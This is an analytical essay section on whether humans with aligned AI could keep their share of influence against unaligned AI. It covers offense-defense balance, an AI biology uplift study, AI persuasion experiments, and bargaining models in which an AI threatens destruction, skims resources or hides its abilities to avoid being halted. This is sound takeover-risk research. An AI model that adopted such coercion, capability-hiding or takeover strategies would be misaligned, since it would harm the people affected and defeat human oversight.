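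The best counterexample to van Merwijk's thesis is his own example of seL4, the operating-system core protected by mathematical proofs. Such a proof works even against attacks nobody has thought of, and writing it requires little skill at hacking. In the calculation above, it would be like one defence that blocks all four methods. The nearest equivalent for human bodies is an air filter that stops every airborne germ, whereas a vaccine stops only one. General defences also have gaps, since a proof covers only the properties its authors wrote down and an air filter doesn't protect crops.

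### Byrnes's verdict

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic than Christiano. In his 2022 post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he doubts that careful people with well-controlled AI could protect everyone from systems that careless people had let loose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.)

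He accepts the logic of the strategy-stealing argument. If humans with aligned AI started with half of all resources and could do everything unaligned AI could do, he would expect them to end up with half of the long-term future. But he thinks they can't do everything unaligned AI can. Unaligned AI can use wars, pandemics and food shortages against people, or even remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and people can't do nearly as much to AI by the same means. He adds that people quarrel among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and may make their own AI less capable to keep it safe.

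Byrnes noted that all of this was already in Christiano's essay. He admired the essay's details but would have concluded instead that the strategy-stealing assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth more thought.

Christiano also says that the assumption isn't strictly true, so he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much the exceptions matter. If unaligned AI merely gained resources twice as effectively as each human group, humans would still keep most of their share. But most of Byrnes's examples are attacks that could end the contest, and a larger lead in resources gives little protection against those unless people can turn it into defences. Byrnes's verdict therefore depends heavily on whether defence can work.

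### The case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that it can. He was replying to a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Buterin accepts the scenario's forecast of rapid AI progress for the sake of argument, but concludes that none of the AI's main weapons (biology, hacking and persuasion) is sure to succeed.

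Buterin's argument about biology uses the scenario's own assumptions. If medicine has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and keeps speeding up, he finds it implausible that people in mid-2030 will still be defenceless against infection. They might wear a device that detects a germ or poison, prints a treatment and injects it at once. He also expects robots and new manufacturing methods to let communities make far more of what they need without global supply chains. He acknowledges that his arguments about biology don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms.

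Readers of Buterin's post made two main objections. One was that answering the listed methods of attack one by one is not enough, because a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people could list in advance. The other came from a commenter in the discussion thread *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, who challenged Buterin to write a few pages of alternative history, running to about 2035. These would explain either how the misaligned AIs fail to take over although corporate and political leaders already trust them, or why the leaders would never come to trust them. The commenter predicted that Buterin would struggle with details, such as who builds the tools that are supposed to help people resist the AI's persuasion.

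The same difficulty affects the wearable device. If AI systems do most of the research, they would probably design it, and a device that can inject anything into its wearer is a good defence only if its designer is trustworthy. Robots and local factories also help both sides. They would make people less dependent on fragile supply chains, but an AI would need them to do without people.

### More than one offense-defense balance

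Buterin and his critics both discuss whether attack or defence has the advantage. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, argues that this question has no single answer. It defines the offense-defense balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If invaders of a mountainous country must spend three times as much as its defenders, the ratio is 3:1 and favours defence.

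The ratio depends on what the attacker wants. In the essay's example, the invader needs 3:1 to seize half of the country. If it tries to seize the whole country, the defenders have to spread their small population thinly, and the ratio falls to 1:1. Similarly, protecting enough people from an AI attack for humanity to survive could take far fewer resources than protecting everyone, so defenders might have the advantage in preventing extinction but not in preventing mass murder.

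Each pair of rivals also has two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose the mountainous country could attack the invader for a sixth of what the invader would have to spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives 1:2, which the essay calls the compound balance. Because it favours offence, both countries have a reason to strike first, even though one of them is hard to invade. For people and an unaligned AI, one balance covers attacks on human bodies and the other covers attacks on the AI's chips and power. Better medicine would make people easier to defend, but it would not make the AI easier to switch off.

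Defending against one enemy can even help another. In the essay, a third country has biological weapons but doesn't use them against the invader because the disease might spread back across the border. The invader then builds an impenetrable wall to keep out both its neighbours' armies. The wall would also keep infected people in, so the third country can now attack safely. Sealed shelters for a few thousand people could have a similar effect if they made someone inside more willing to release a disease outside.

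The essay still favours defence as a goal, but it disputes the belief that developing more defensive technology is enough regardless of who the rivals are or what they want.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* looks at several domains and also finds that the balance varies between them. It recommends many layers of defence, so that one layer stops attacks that another misses. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let through only one attack in a thousand. But if an AI can win outright in any one domain, successful defence in the others won't save people. The post also notes that defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. It concludes that people might face an existential threat even after solving alignment.

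Buterin said in an interview that strong defence in some domains can make up for weak defence in others. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader asked how good computer security could make up for weak defences against disease. It could do so only partly, for instance by keeping an AI out of the laboratories it would need. It would help little against a pathogen that was already spreading.

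If attackers have the advantage in even one decisive domain, having many well-aligned AI systems might not make people safe. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd imagines a world in which many groups each have an AGI that follows their orders. He compares it to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and thinks the first to attack, after secretly improving its intelligence and weapons, would probably win. He says there are good arguments that this isn't inevitable. The attacker might be a human group with a perfectly obedient AI, so the weakness of human bodies would also put human groups in danger from one another.

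### Evidence from the laboratory

Direct evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier is limited. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

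Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A larger share of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could also have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

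So few participants finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts had predicted that 27% of participants would succeed with models and 12% without them. Participants also didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

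The experiment tested whether AI can guide a beginner through laboratory work. It didn't test the most worrying attacker for the strategy-stealing assumption, an unaligned AI with money. Such an AI could hire experienced technicians, perhaps without telling them what the work was for, or use automated laboratories. The experiment didn't test defence either, so it can't show whether AI speeds up the design of pathogens more than the development of vaccines.

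### Skills that both sides can use

In cybersecurity, researchers can test AI systems acting on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs some of these tests on mock computer networks called cyber ranges. In 2026 it reported rapid progress, with the newest models able to carry out longer attacks than their predecessors. Breaking into a mock network doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended real one, let alone beat defenders who used the same model.

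Defenders can use the same skills. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, points out that someone who finds a software flaw can either fix it or exploit it, and that the vast majority of people want it fixed. In software security, the human coalition can copy the AI's strategy. If it has 99 times as much computing power, it can search for flaws with 99 times as many copies of an equally good model, and one repair can protect every computer that runs the same program.

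The coalition's advantage shrinks when repairs are slow. PauseAI notes that installing a patch takes longer than making an attack. Suppose an attacker and the defenders both find the same new flaw each month, and the defenders take a month to install each repair. At any moment, the attacker will know of one flaw, on average, that still works. Searching harder helps the defenders only if they find the flaws earlier. Otherwise they have to install repairs faster.

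Repairing bodies is much slower than repairing software. A new vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and each person's body needs days or weeks to respond to it. So even if the two sides had equally good AI for biology and for hacking, people's computers would be easier to defend than their bodies.

### How well AI persuades

An attacker who can persuade people doesn't need to harm them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to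 politics. The participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, the top 10% of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI beat them |
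|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. This tested whether unaided people could steal an AI's strategy. They had the AI's instructions and could study its method at leisure, but they couldn't carry it out because it relied on writing far faster than a person can. The AI wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 in a minute and a half.

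When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners felt lied to had almost no connection with whether their partner's claims were false.

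In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

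These were also conversations between strangers, with volunteers paid to spend about 15 minutes on them. Moving someone a few points on a policy question is much easier than persuading an official to hand over a power station. The results still suggest that someone supervising an AI shouldn't count on winning an argument with it.

The experiments didn't test one AI against another. An aligned AI could write as fast as an opposing AI and check its claims as they arrived, so a human coalition that includes AI systems can take this action too. If both sides' systems were equally persuasive, the remaining danger would be that one side had an easier case to make.

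### Values that are easier to argue for

Christiano's sixth failure of the strategy-stealing assumption is that some values may be easier to spread than others, even when equally skilled persuaders argue for both. A value that fits in a slogan has an advantage over one that needs a long explanation. People with subtle values can copy the slogan-writer's research methods, advertising budget and choice of audience, but not the slogan itself, because it would win converts to the slogan-writer's values. Simplifying their own message might work better, but only by recruiting people to a cruder version of what they believe.

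A small difference in persuasiveness could outweigh a large majority. Suppose 99% of people hold a subtle value and 1% hold a simple one. Each year, arguments for the simple value persuade 2% of the people who hold the subtle one, while arguments for the subtle value persuade 1% of the people who hold the simple one. The subtle value's share falls to 69% after 20 years and 48% after 50, and it eventually approaches one-third. It would approach one-third from any starting share, so an initial majority only delays the outcome.

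The model assumes that converts stay converted unless the other side wins them back, and that both sides can reach everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion faded rapidly, which counts against the first assumption, at least for single conversations. Cheap AI makes the second more plausible than it used to be, although spam filters and identity checks can still keep a persuader out. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show whether some values have this kind of advantage. The AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, but that doesn't show how well it would have done arguing the opposite side.

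People may adopt a simpler value because they've heard a good argument for it. This need not be a loss, since their earlier selves might have approved. Changes of mind threaten the strategy-stealing assumption when people would reject them if they understood the cause. Both the people themselves and an AI that tries to serve them may find it very hard to tell these two kinds of change apart.

The coalition could protect some people by isolating them with filtered air and their own food supply, and by showing them only messages that their AI systems had checked. This might take few resources, since a small group could make decisions for everyone else. The other drawbacks are mostly losses of things that people wanted to protect. The isolated group would lose ordinary contact with friends and strangers, and much of the experience that helps people work out what they value, while everyone outside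 would have to trust the group.

A milder form of isolation would limit how fast and how much an AI can write to a person. In the experiments, such a limit removed the AI's advantage over elite debaters, but not over ordinary people. An unaligned AI would not limit itself, so whoever runs the messaging service would have to enforce the limit.

An AI that filters a person's messages can also steer that person by choosing which arguments they see, without making any arguments of its own. If the person can't check those choices, isolation protects them from many possible manipulators but leaves them exposed to manipulation by the AI doing the filtering.

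## Threats and bargaining power

An attacker who could destroy what other people value may gain more by demanding concessions than by attacking. Christiano lists such threats as the seventh way the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. In his example, agents who make up 1% of the total threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the other 99% would rather keep half than lose everything, they may agree. Their share then falls from 99% to 50%, even though the threat is never carried out.

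### What a threat is worth

In 1950 John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide something when both can gain from an agreement. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

Suppose that the total is 1 and that payoffs are linear, so a share twice as large is worth twice as much. Each party then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If humans would get d_H without an agreement and the AI would get d_A, the AI's share under the agreement is

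(1 + d_A − d_H)/2.

If both sides keep what they have when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0.99, 0.01). An agreement adds nothing, so the split stays at 99 to 1. If the AI can reduce both sides to zero, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the split is 50 to 50.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases where the parties can make threats. With linear payoffs, only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so a threat improves the threatener's bargaining position if carrying it out would lower the other party's payoff by more than the threatener's own. Destroying the world would lower the humans' payoff by 0.99 and the AI's by only 0.01.

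A united majority could build the same weapon, but the threat that gains the AI 49 percentage points would gain the majority nothing. If the AI has already made its threat, both sides get zero when talks fail, and a second threat doesn't change that. If the AI has made no threat, the majority would hurt itself by making one, because moving the disagreement point from (0.99, 0.01) to (0, 0) cuts the majority's share from 99% to 50%.

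### A hundred parties with a veto each

Suppose instead that the majority splits into 99 groups, each the size of the AI, as in Taylor's proof, and that each group can also destroy the world. All hundred parties then get nothing unless everyone agrees. Nash's solution for many parties maximises the product of their gains, which gives each party 1%, so the human groups together again get 99%.

The same people therefore get 99% if they bargain separately and 50% if they bargain as one. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by joining forces, which economists call the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in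 pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but can benefit them in other situations, such as when some of the parties could achieve something without the rest.

One explanation is that groups that form a coalition give up most of their chances to speak. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, models a chance to speak as the right to make a proposal. Each coalition first agrees on a proposal, and then one coalition's proposal is randomly chosen for a vote. If every coalition is equally likely to be chosen, 99 groups that unite against one AI make the proposal half the time instead of 99 times out of 100. Vidal-Puga then makes each coalition's chance proportional to its number of members. With this change, his formula gives the united majority 99% in the example with a hundred vetoes.

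He also applies the rule to a three-person example from other economists, in which two people without full information bargain jointly against a third. Each of the two expects about 1.135 when bargaining alone, 1.125 when their coalition counts as one bargainer, and 1.167 when it counts as two.

Bargaining theory doesn't settle how much a group's size should count. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions from several general conditions. In each solution, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent. If the exponent is 0, size makes no difference and the 99 united groups get 50%. If it is 1/2, they get 91%, and if it is 1, they get 99%.

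Giving larger coalitions more bargaining power would also help an AI that can copy itself. Vidal-Puga accepts that someone who contributes nothing may still add to a coalition's bargaining power. Suppose two people can share a sum only if both agree, and each expects half. If one of them teams up with a bystander whose consent nobody needs, his formula raises that side's expected share to two-thirds. By the same logic, an AI that sent 9,801 copies of itself to negotiate with 99 human groups would get 99%.

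Copies of one AI are not really separate parties, because they all want the same thing, but the same is true of human groups that share values. Suppose the AI already has half of the total, leaving each human group with about 0.5%. A group that cares only about its own holdings could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets 10%. It would risk half a percentage point to gain nine and a half, so the others have reason to take the threat seriously. Threats like this would force the AI back down to 1%.

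Suppose a group that cares about what all 99 groups hold makes the same threat to take the extra share from the AI. It could gain nine and a half points but would risk the 50% that humans still have, whereas the AI risked one point to gain 49. The group's threat is therefore much harder to believe, even if it owns the same weapon. People would also be threatening to destroy things they value that aren't counted in shares of influence, such as the lives of their families.

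Even if people could make such threats believable, having a hundred parties ready to destroy the world would be very dangerous. If each independently had a 1% chance of carrying out its threat by mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%.

### Answers to a threat

The AI's threat may not be credible either. If people refuse its demand, the AI can destroy everything and lose its 1%, or back down and keep it. An AI that only wants resources would back down. To make the threat credible, it would have to commit in advance, for example by building a device that goes off unless people give in.

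People can also commit in advance never to give in. If the AI knows this before it makes its threat, it has nothing to gain from threatening them. But if the AI commits first, people must choose between half and nothing. If both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, both lose everything.

A policy of refusing must be very reliable to deter a weak opponent. Suppose the AI has committed itself to the threat, and people refuse with probability r. The AI then gets an average share of (1 − r)/2, compared with 0.01 if it makes no threat. It therefore gains from the threat unless the chance of refusal is at least 98%. An AI that already held 20% would have more to lose, so a 60% chance of refusal would be enough to remove its gain.

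Leaders who faced a real threat would find it hard to keep a policy of never giving in, since by then giving in would save half the world. They could hand the decision to an AI system that would always refuse, but they would be trusting it to let the world end rather than give in.

These problems would remain even if every AI system served some human group, because the groups could use their systems to threaten each other. A research agenda published by the EA Foundation lists coercion and destructive conflict among the failures of cooperation that advanced AI systems might cause.

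Preventing anyone from building the weapon avoids the question of who commits first. Even partly successful prevention helps. Suppose an attack would destroy everything with probability q and otherwise leave both sides with what they had. Under Nash's solution, the AI's share is then 0.01 + 0.49q, which falls as q falls.

| Chance that the attack would succeed | AI's share under the agreement |
|---|---|
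| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% |

Better defences against physical attack reduce what the AI can demand, even if no attack ever happens. Shelters would have a similar effect. If humans could save half of what they have while the AI lost everything, the AI's share would fall from 50% to about 25%.

Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a bargaining solution in which a coalition's ability to walk out only sets a minimum for what it must receive. Suppose two human groups and an AI all get nothing if talks fail, but the two groups could leave together with half of the total. If the groups bargained as one party, Nash's solution would give them that half plus half of the rest, or 75%. Ray and Vohra's solution splits the total equally among the three parties. The two groups together get two-thirds, so being able to leave would raise their share only if they could leave with more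 than that.

Changing what the AI wants could also weaken its threats. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies consider making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that a modest but certain payment would buy their cooperation.

### Mohseni's model

In Christiano's example, humans start with nearly everything. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether people can stay at least as well off as they were before AI if AI is far more capable than they are and does not care about them. In that world, people may be the ones who rely on threats.

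His model has one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. Four other quantities describe what each side needs and what it could lose:

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour and institutions. At θ = 0 it depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.
- The humans' cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that they would lose if bargaining failed.
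- The AI's cost of conflict, γ, is what it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and human help.
- The share that humans need, x_h, is the share that would make them exactly as well off as they were before AI. It can be well below 1, because AI makes resources more productive.

Mohseni's main point is that people do not return to life before AI if talks fail. Their disagreement point, the outcome without a deal, is a world where they may lose land, energy and materials to an AI that can outbid or overpower them. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and better for both sides than conflict, but still leave people worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

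The first result is easiest to see when the AI is fully independent. It then produces in proportion to its share of resources, so an agreement gives it a fraction 1 − x of its maximum output. A conflict would leave it with 1 − γ. It accepts an agreement only if x is less than γ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before, so a suitable agreement exists only if

x_h < γ.

If the AI still needs people, it will also give up resources to keep their help, which adds 1 − θ of its output. The condition becomes x_h < 1 − θ + γ. (The share needed to keep human labour and institutions going must be below the same limit for the condition to be sufficient.)

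Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter as many to live as well as before. The table assumes that 5% is enough to keep human labour and institutions going.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's cost of conflict (γ) | Upper limit on what the AI would give up | Can people do better than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | No |
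| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | No |

If the AI is fully independent, people must be able to make it lose more than a quarter of its output. This gets harder as the AI becomes more capable, because γ is a fraction of that output. Destroying 30 units would be a 30% loss for an AI that made 100 units, but only a 3% loss for one that made 1,000.

A "yes" in the table means that a good enough agreement exists, but people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer people no more than it must. Suppose people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks failed. In the example, even if the AI depended on them completely, it could then get them to agree by offering about 9.5% of resources, which would leave them half as well off as before.

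Keeping a quarter of all resources is also a much lower standard than strategy-stealing, under which people who start with 99% end up with 99%. In Mohseni's model, people could be better off than before AI and still lose most of their influence over the future.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, its bargaining power grows, conflict harms people more, and the AI loses a smaller fraction of its output to conflict. He gives reasons for these assumptions but does not derive them from the model. New kinds of work might keep people useful indefinitely, in which case θ would stay below 1. If an independent AI could get what it wanted without touching anything people had, δ would be zero and people would keep their old standard of living.

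The model also lets the AI care about people, with a weight α between 0 and 1. Mohseni shows that when people have no leverage left, α may have to be close to 1 to keep them above their old standard of living. This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as its abilities grow. He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, and under this assumption about 42% of them required an α of at least 0.9. None did when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its abilities. These percentages depend on the range of parameters he chose and are not probabilities.

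### Promises and replaceable partners

An AI whose power is growing might promise to keep treating people well, but people may doubt it will do so once it is stronger. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can halt the development of more capable AI and keep their current agreement. They halt it if they expect a worse deal later, even when some other division would have made both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself to such a division in advance, people would let development continue.

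Making the AI care more about people doesn't always reduce this waste. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, people halt development at a loss to both sides in 65% of possible future situations if the AI does not care about them at all, and in 86% if α is 0.8. A more caring AI makes the current agreement better for people, so they have more to lose by continuing development. The wasteful halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995.

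Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI systems while people still have leverage, because later the AI could bargain over the terms from a stronger position and might outwit whoever enforces them. He also warns against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since any capable AI that wanted to continue would then have a reason to hide its abilities.

In his model, splitting into many parties helps people when every party has a veto, as in the example with a hundred parties, but hurts them when the AI needs only one. If any one of several identical human groups can provide the help the AI needs, they will undercut each other until the price leaves them no better off than if talks had failed. A union that controlled the supply could still demand a good price.

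The benefit might also go to only a few people. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computer chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95% need an α of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI is only half independent, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and lose more from conflict.

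### Trade, skim or steal

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about an AI that cares nothing for people. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It can trade for the zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking some and leaving people enough to keep producing.

The AI trades instead of stealing if people can punish theft and would actually do so. Thompson's condition is that people would be better off punishing the AI than letting it keep what it stole. The threat is then believable without any special commitment, because people would want to carry it out when the time came.

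He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less, stealing everything today means losing their output tomorrow. If they have nowhere to go, they will still produce less after losing everything. In both cases the AI compares the same three amounts. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything now, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after it has stolen. It prefers to skim if

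δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ now measures the AI's patience, meaning how much it values income one period later compared with income today. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI skims as long as its patience is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In this case, he says, it would rule like a rational autocrat.

In his hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, since the AI would steal any surplus. An AI that wants more has to pay for goods before people produce them. It does so if its patience is at least I/E, where I is what it would get by ignoring people and E is what the trade is worth to it. If I is 4 and E is 5, its patience must be at least 0.8.

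Withholding output in this way is a much more believable threat than destroying the world. Carrying it out is in people's own interest, since they have no reason to produce a surplus they expect the AI to steal. A large majority can also make this threat more effectively than a small group, as long as the AI wants what the majority produces.

Thompson's results depend on people producing something the AI would rather take or buy from them than make itself. He argues that even an AI that was better than people at producing zinc might leave the work to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. Mohseni replies to arguments of this kind that what people add must be worth more to the AI than the resources they need to live as well as before.

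Patience also protects people less if the AI expects to replace them. Suppose that in each period there is a chance h that machines take over zinc production, after which the AI gains nothing from human output. In the numerical example, an AI with a patience of 0.95 would still skim as long as 0.95 × (1 − h) was at least 0.5, which means h below about 47%. But the same patience would give it a strong reason to invest in those machines.

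Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm people as a by-product of its other activities, and suggests they could pay it to do less harm. They would have to offer something it could neither produce more cheaply nor take. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the costs they could still impose on it. This is the case in Mohseni's model where γ must exceed x_h.

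## Caution, scruples and patience as handicaps

People may be able to gain influence by an action but refuse to take it because they would have to give up something they care about more. An unaligned AI that doesn't care about that thing has no reason to hold back. Refusing can reduce people's influence by a fixed factor, which a 99% majority can easily withstand, or it can slow their growth, so that their disadvantage increases every year.

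### Risks that only one side will run

The eighth failure Christiano lists is about recklessness. A new technology might make its users more powerful but carry some risk of destroying everything. Agents that don't mind a catastrophe can use it immediately, while everyone else waits for it to become safe.

An AI may also be reckless because it has little to lose. Suppose a technology doubles its user's resources if it works and destroys everything if it fails. An AI with 1% of all resources would raise its share to almost 2% if the technology worked, so it gains on average as long as the chance of failure is below 49.5%. A human majority with 99% could gain only about half a percentage point, so it should refuse any chance of failure above 0.5%.

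Now suppose that each use of the technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the AI uses it anyway. People can refuse to use it, use it in one joint programme, or let each of the 99 groups use it separately. The table shows people's expected share in each case, counting a catastrophe as zero and treating the risks as independent.

| Technologies the AI uses | Humans refuse | One joint programme | 99 separate programmes |
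|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 36% |
| 7 in a row | 41% | 86% | 0.1% |

When there is only one risky technology, refusing to use it handicaps people once and leaves them no worse off than using it would. With seven in a row, the handicap compounds, and people do better by taking the same risks as the AI, though both sides would then be better off if neither took them. The 99 groups do worst when each copies the AI separately, as in Taylor's proof, because each copy adds another chance of destroying the total.

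The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the extreme example of vacuum decay in a comment on *Can goodness compete?*, a talk that Joe Carlsmith gave in July 2025. In this hypothetical physical event, a region of empty space would collapse to a lower energy, and the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger vacuum decay, one with very few resources could end the contest for everybody, and people could stop it only by policing every place where it might happen. Later in the discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay at about 40%.

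### Rules about means

A paperclip maximizer will lie, cheat or steal whenever that helps, but good agents often have scruples against doing so. Carlsmith lists such scruples among the ways strategy-stealing could fail. An AI system that serves people with these scruples would have to respect them too. This handicap differs from the alignment tax because it comes from what people want, and it would remain even if making an AI obey those people took no extra effort and made it no less capable.

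Some rules make people give up only a single gain. If the AI doubles its resources through a theft that people refuse to imitate, each human group falls behind by a factor of two, but humans still keep 98% under the bound for imperfect copies.

Other rules slow growth. Suppose a coalition gives all its workers, human or digital, one day off in seven, and therefore grows at six-sevenths of the rate of a rival whose resources double every year. Its resources then halve relative to the rival's every seven years, so a lead of 99 to 1 is gone after about 46 years. Carlsmith uses the similar example of a demanding job that allows just enough holiday to keep people working. He fears that competitors could treat consciousness itself as a kind of holiday, and replace conscious workers with unconscious ones that cost less.

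He also doubts that history shows that decent methods win. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but that is a small sample of the possible political strategies. A more competitive strategy might rely on exploitation or tyranny.

Scruples can also help, since people prefer to deal with someone who keeps promises. But an AI can keep its promises for as long as that benefits it and then break them, so people's honesty gives them an advantage only if others can tell that it will last.

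A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that bad agents may also have inconvenient rules. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair because he could choose any rival with an advantage over good values, while the rivals that actually arise may not include the most dangerous ones. He still worried that good agents might have to be ruthless to keep up, whoever they were competing with. He was not surprised that the strategy-stealing assumption came from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results. On that view, a good agent and a paperclip maximizer can behave identically until the end, when only the maximizer makes paperclips.

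### Time to decide what to want

Flexible influence is supposed to let people gather resources now and decide later how to use them. During ordinary growth, even a complete pause for thought is a one-time handicap. If the AI's resources double every year while people's resources stay flat for three years, people fall behind by a factor of eight but still keep about 93% of the total.

Greenblatt suggested that there might be a race to launch space probes, which would put people who want to reflect for longer at a disadvantage. Christiano argued that a few decades make little difference to how much of space people can reach, but his argument doesn't cover how that space is divided. If both sides' probes leave from the same place and travel at the same top speed, the side that launches first arrives first everywhere, even if its head start is only a week. If it can also hold what it reaches,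 a short delay could leave the other side with almost nothing.

The contest might begin within our solar system. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* took from it that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm (a vast set of solar collectors around the sun) would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

People could respond by launching probes early and deciding later what the probes should do with the places they reach. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* explains that this might not happen if companies, police forces or armies control the defensive AI systems, because settling space may be outside their mandate or the people in charge may oppose it.

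Launching early may also be irreversible. A commenter in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk noted that this is true whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. If attackers do, distant settlements may later destroy one another. If defenders do, nobody can intervene in a settlement that causes suffering on a vast scale.

An agent can even gain an advantage by reflecting less than it should by its own standards. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose strategy causes a great deal of suffering. The agent would object if it thought about this, but it never does, so it gets ahead of agents that stop to think.

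### Spending on the present

Christiano's eleventh reason strategy-stealing could fail is that people want things besides influence over the future. In his example, the AI devotes all of its 1% of resources to gaining influence, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. That is 1% of total resources against 9.9%, which would leave the AI with about 9% of the influence and humans with 91%. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing.

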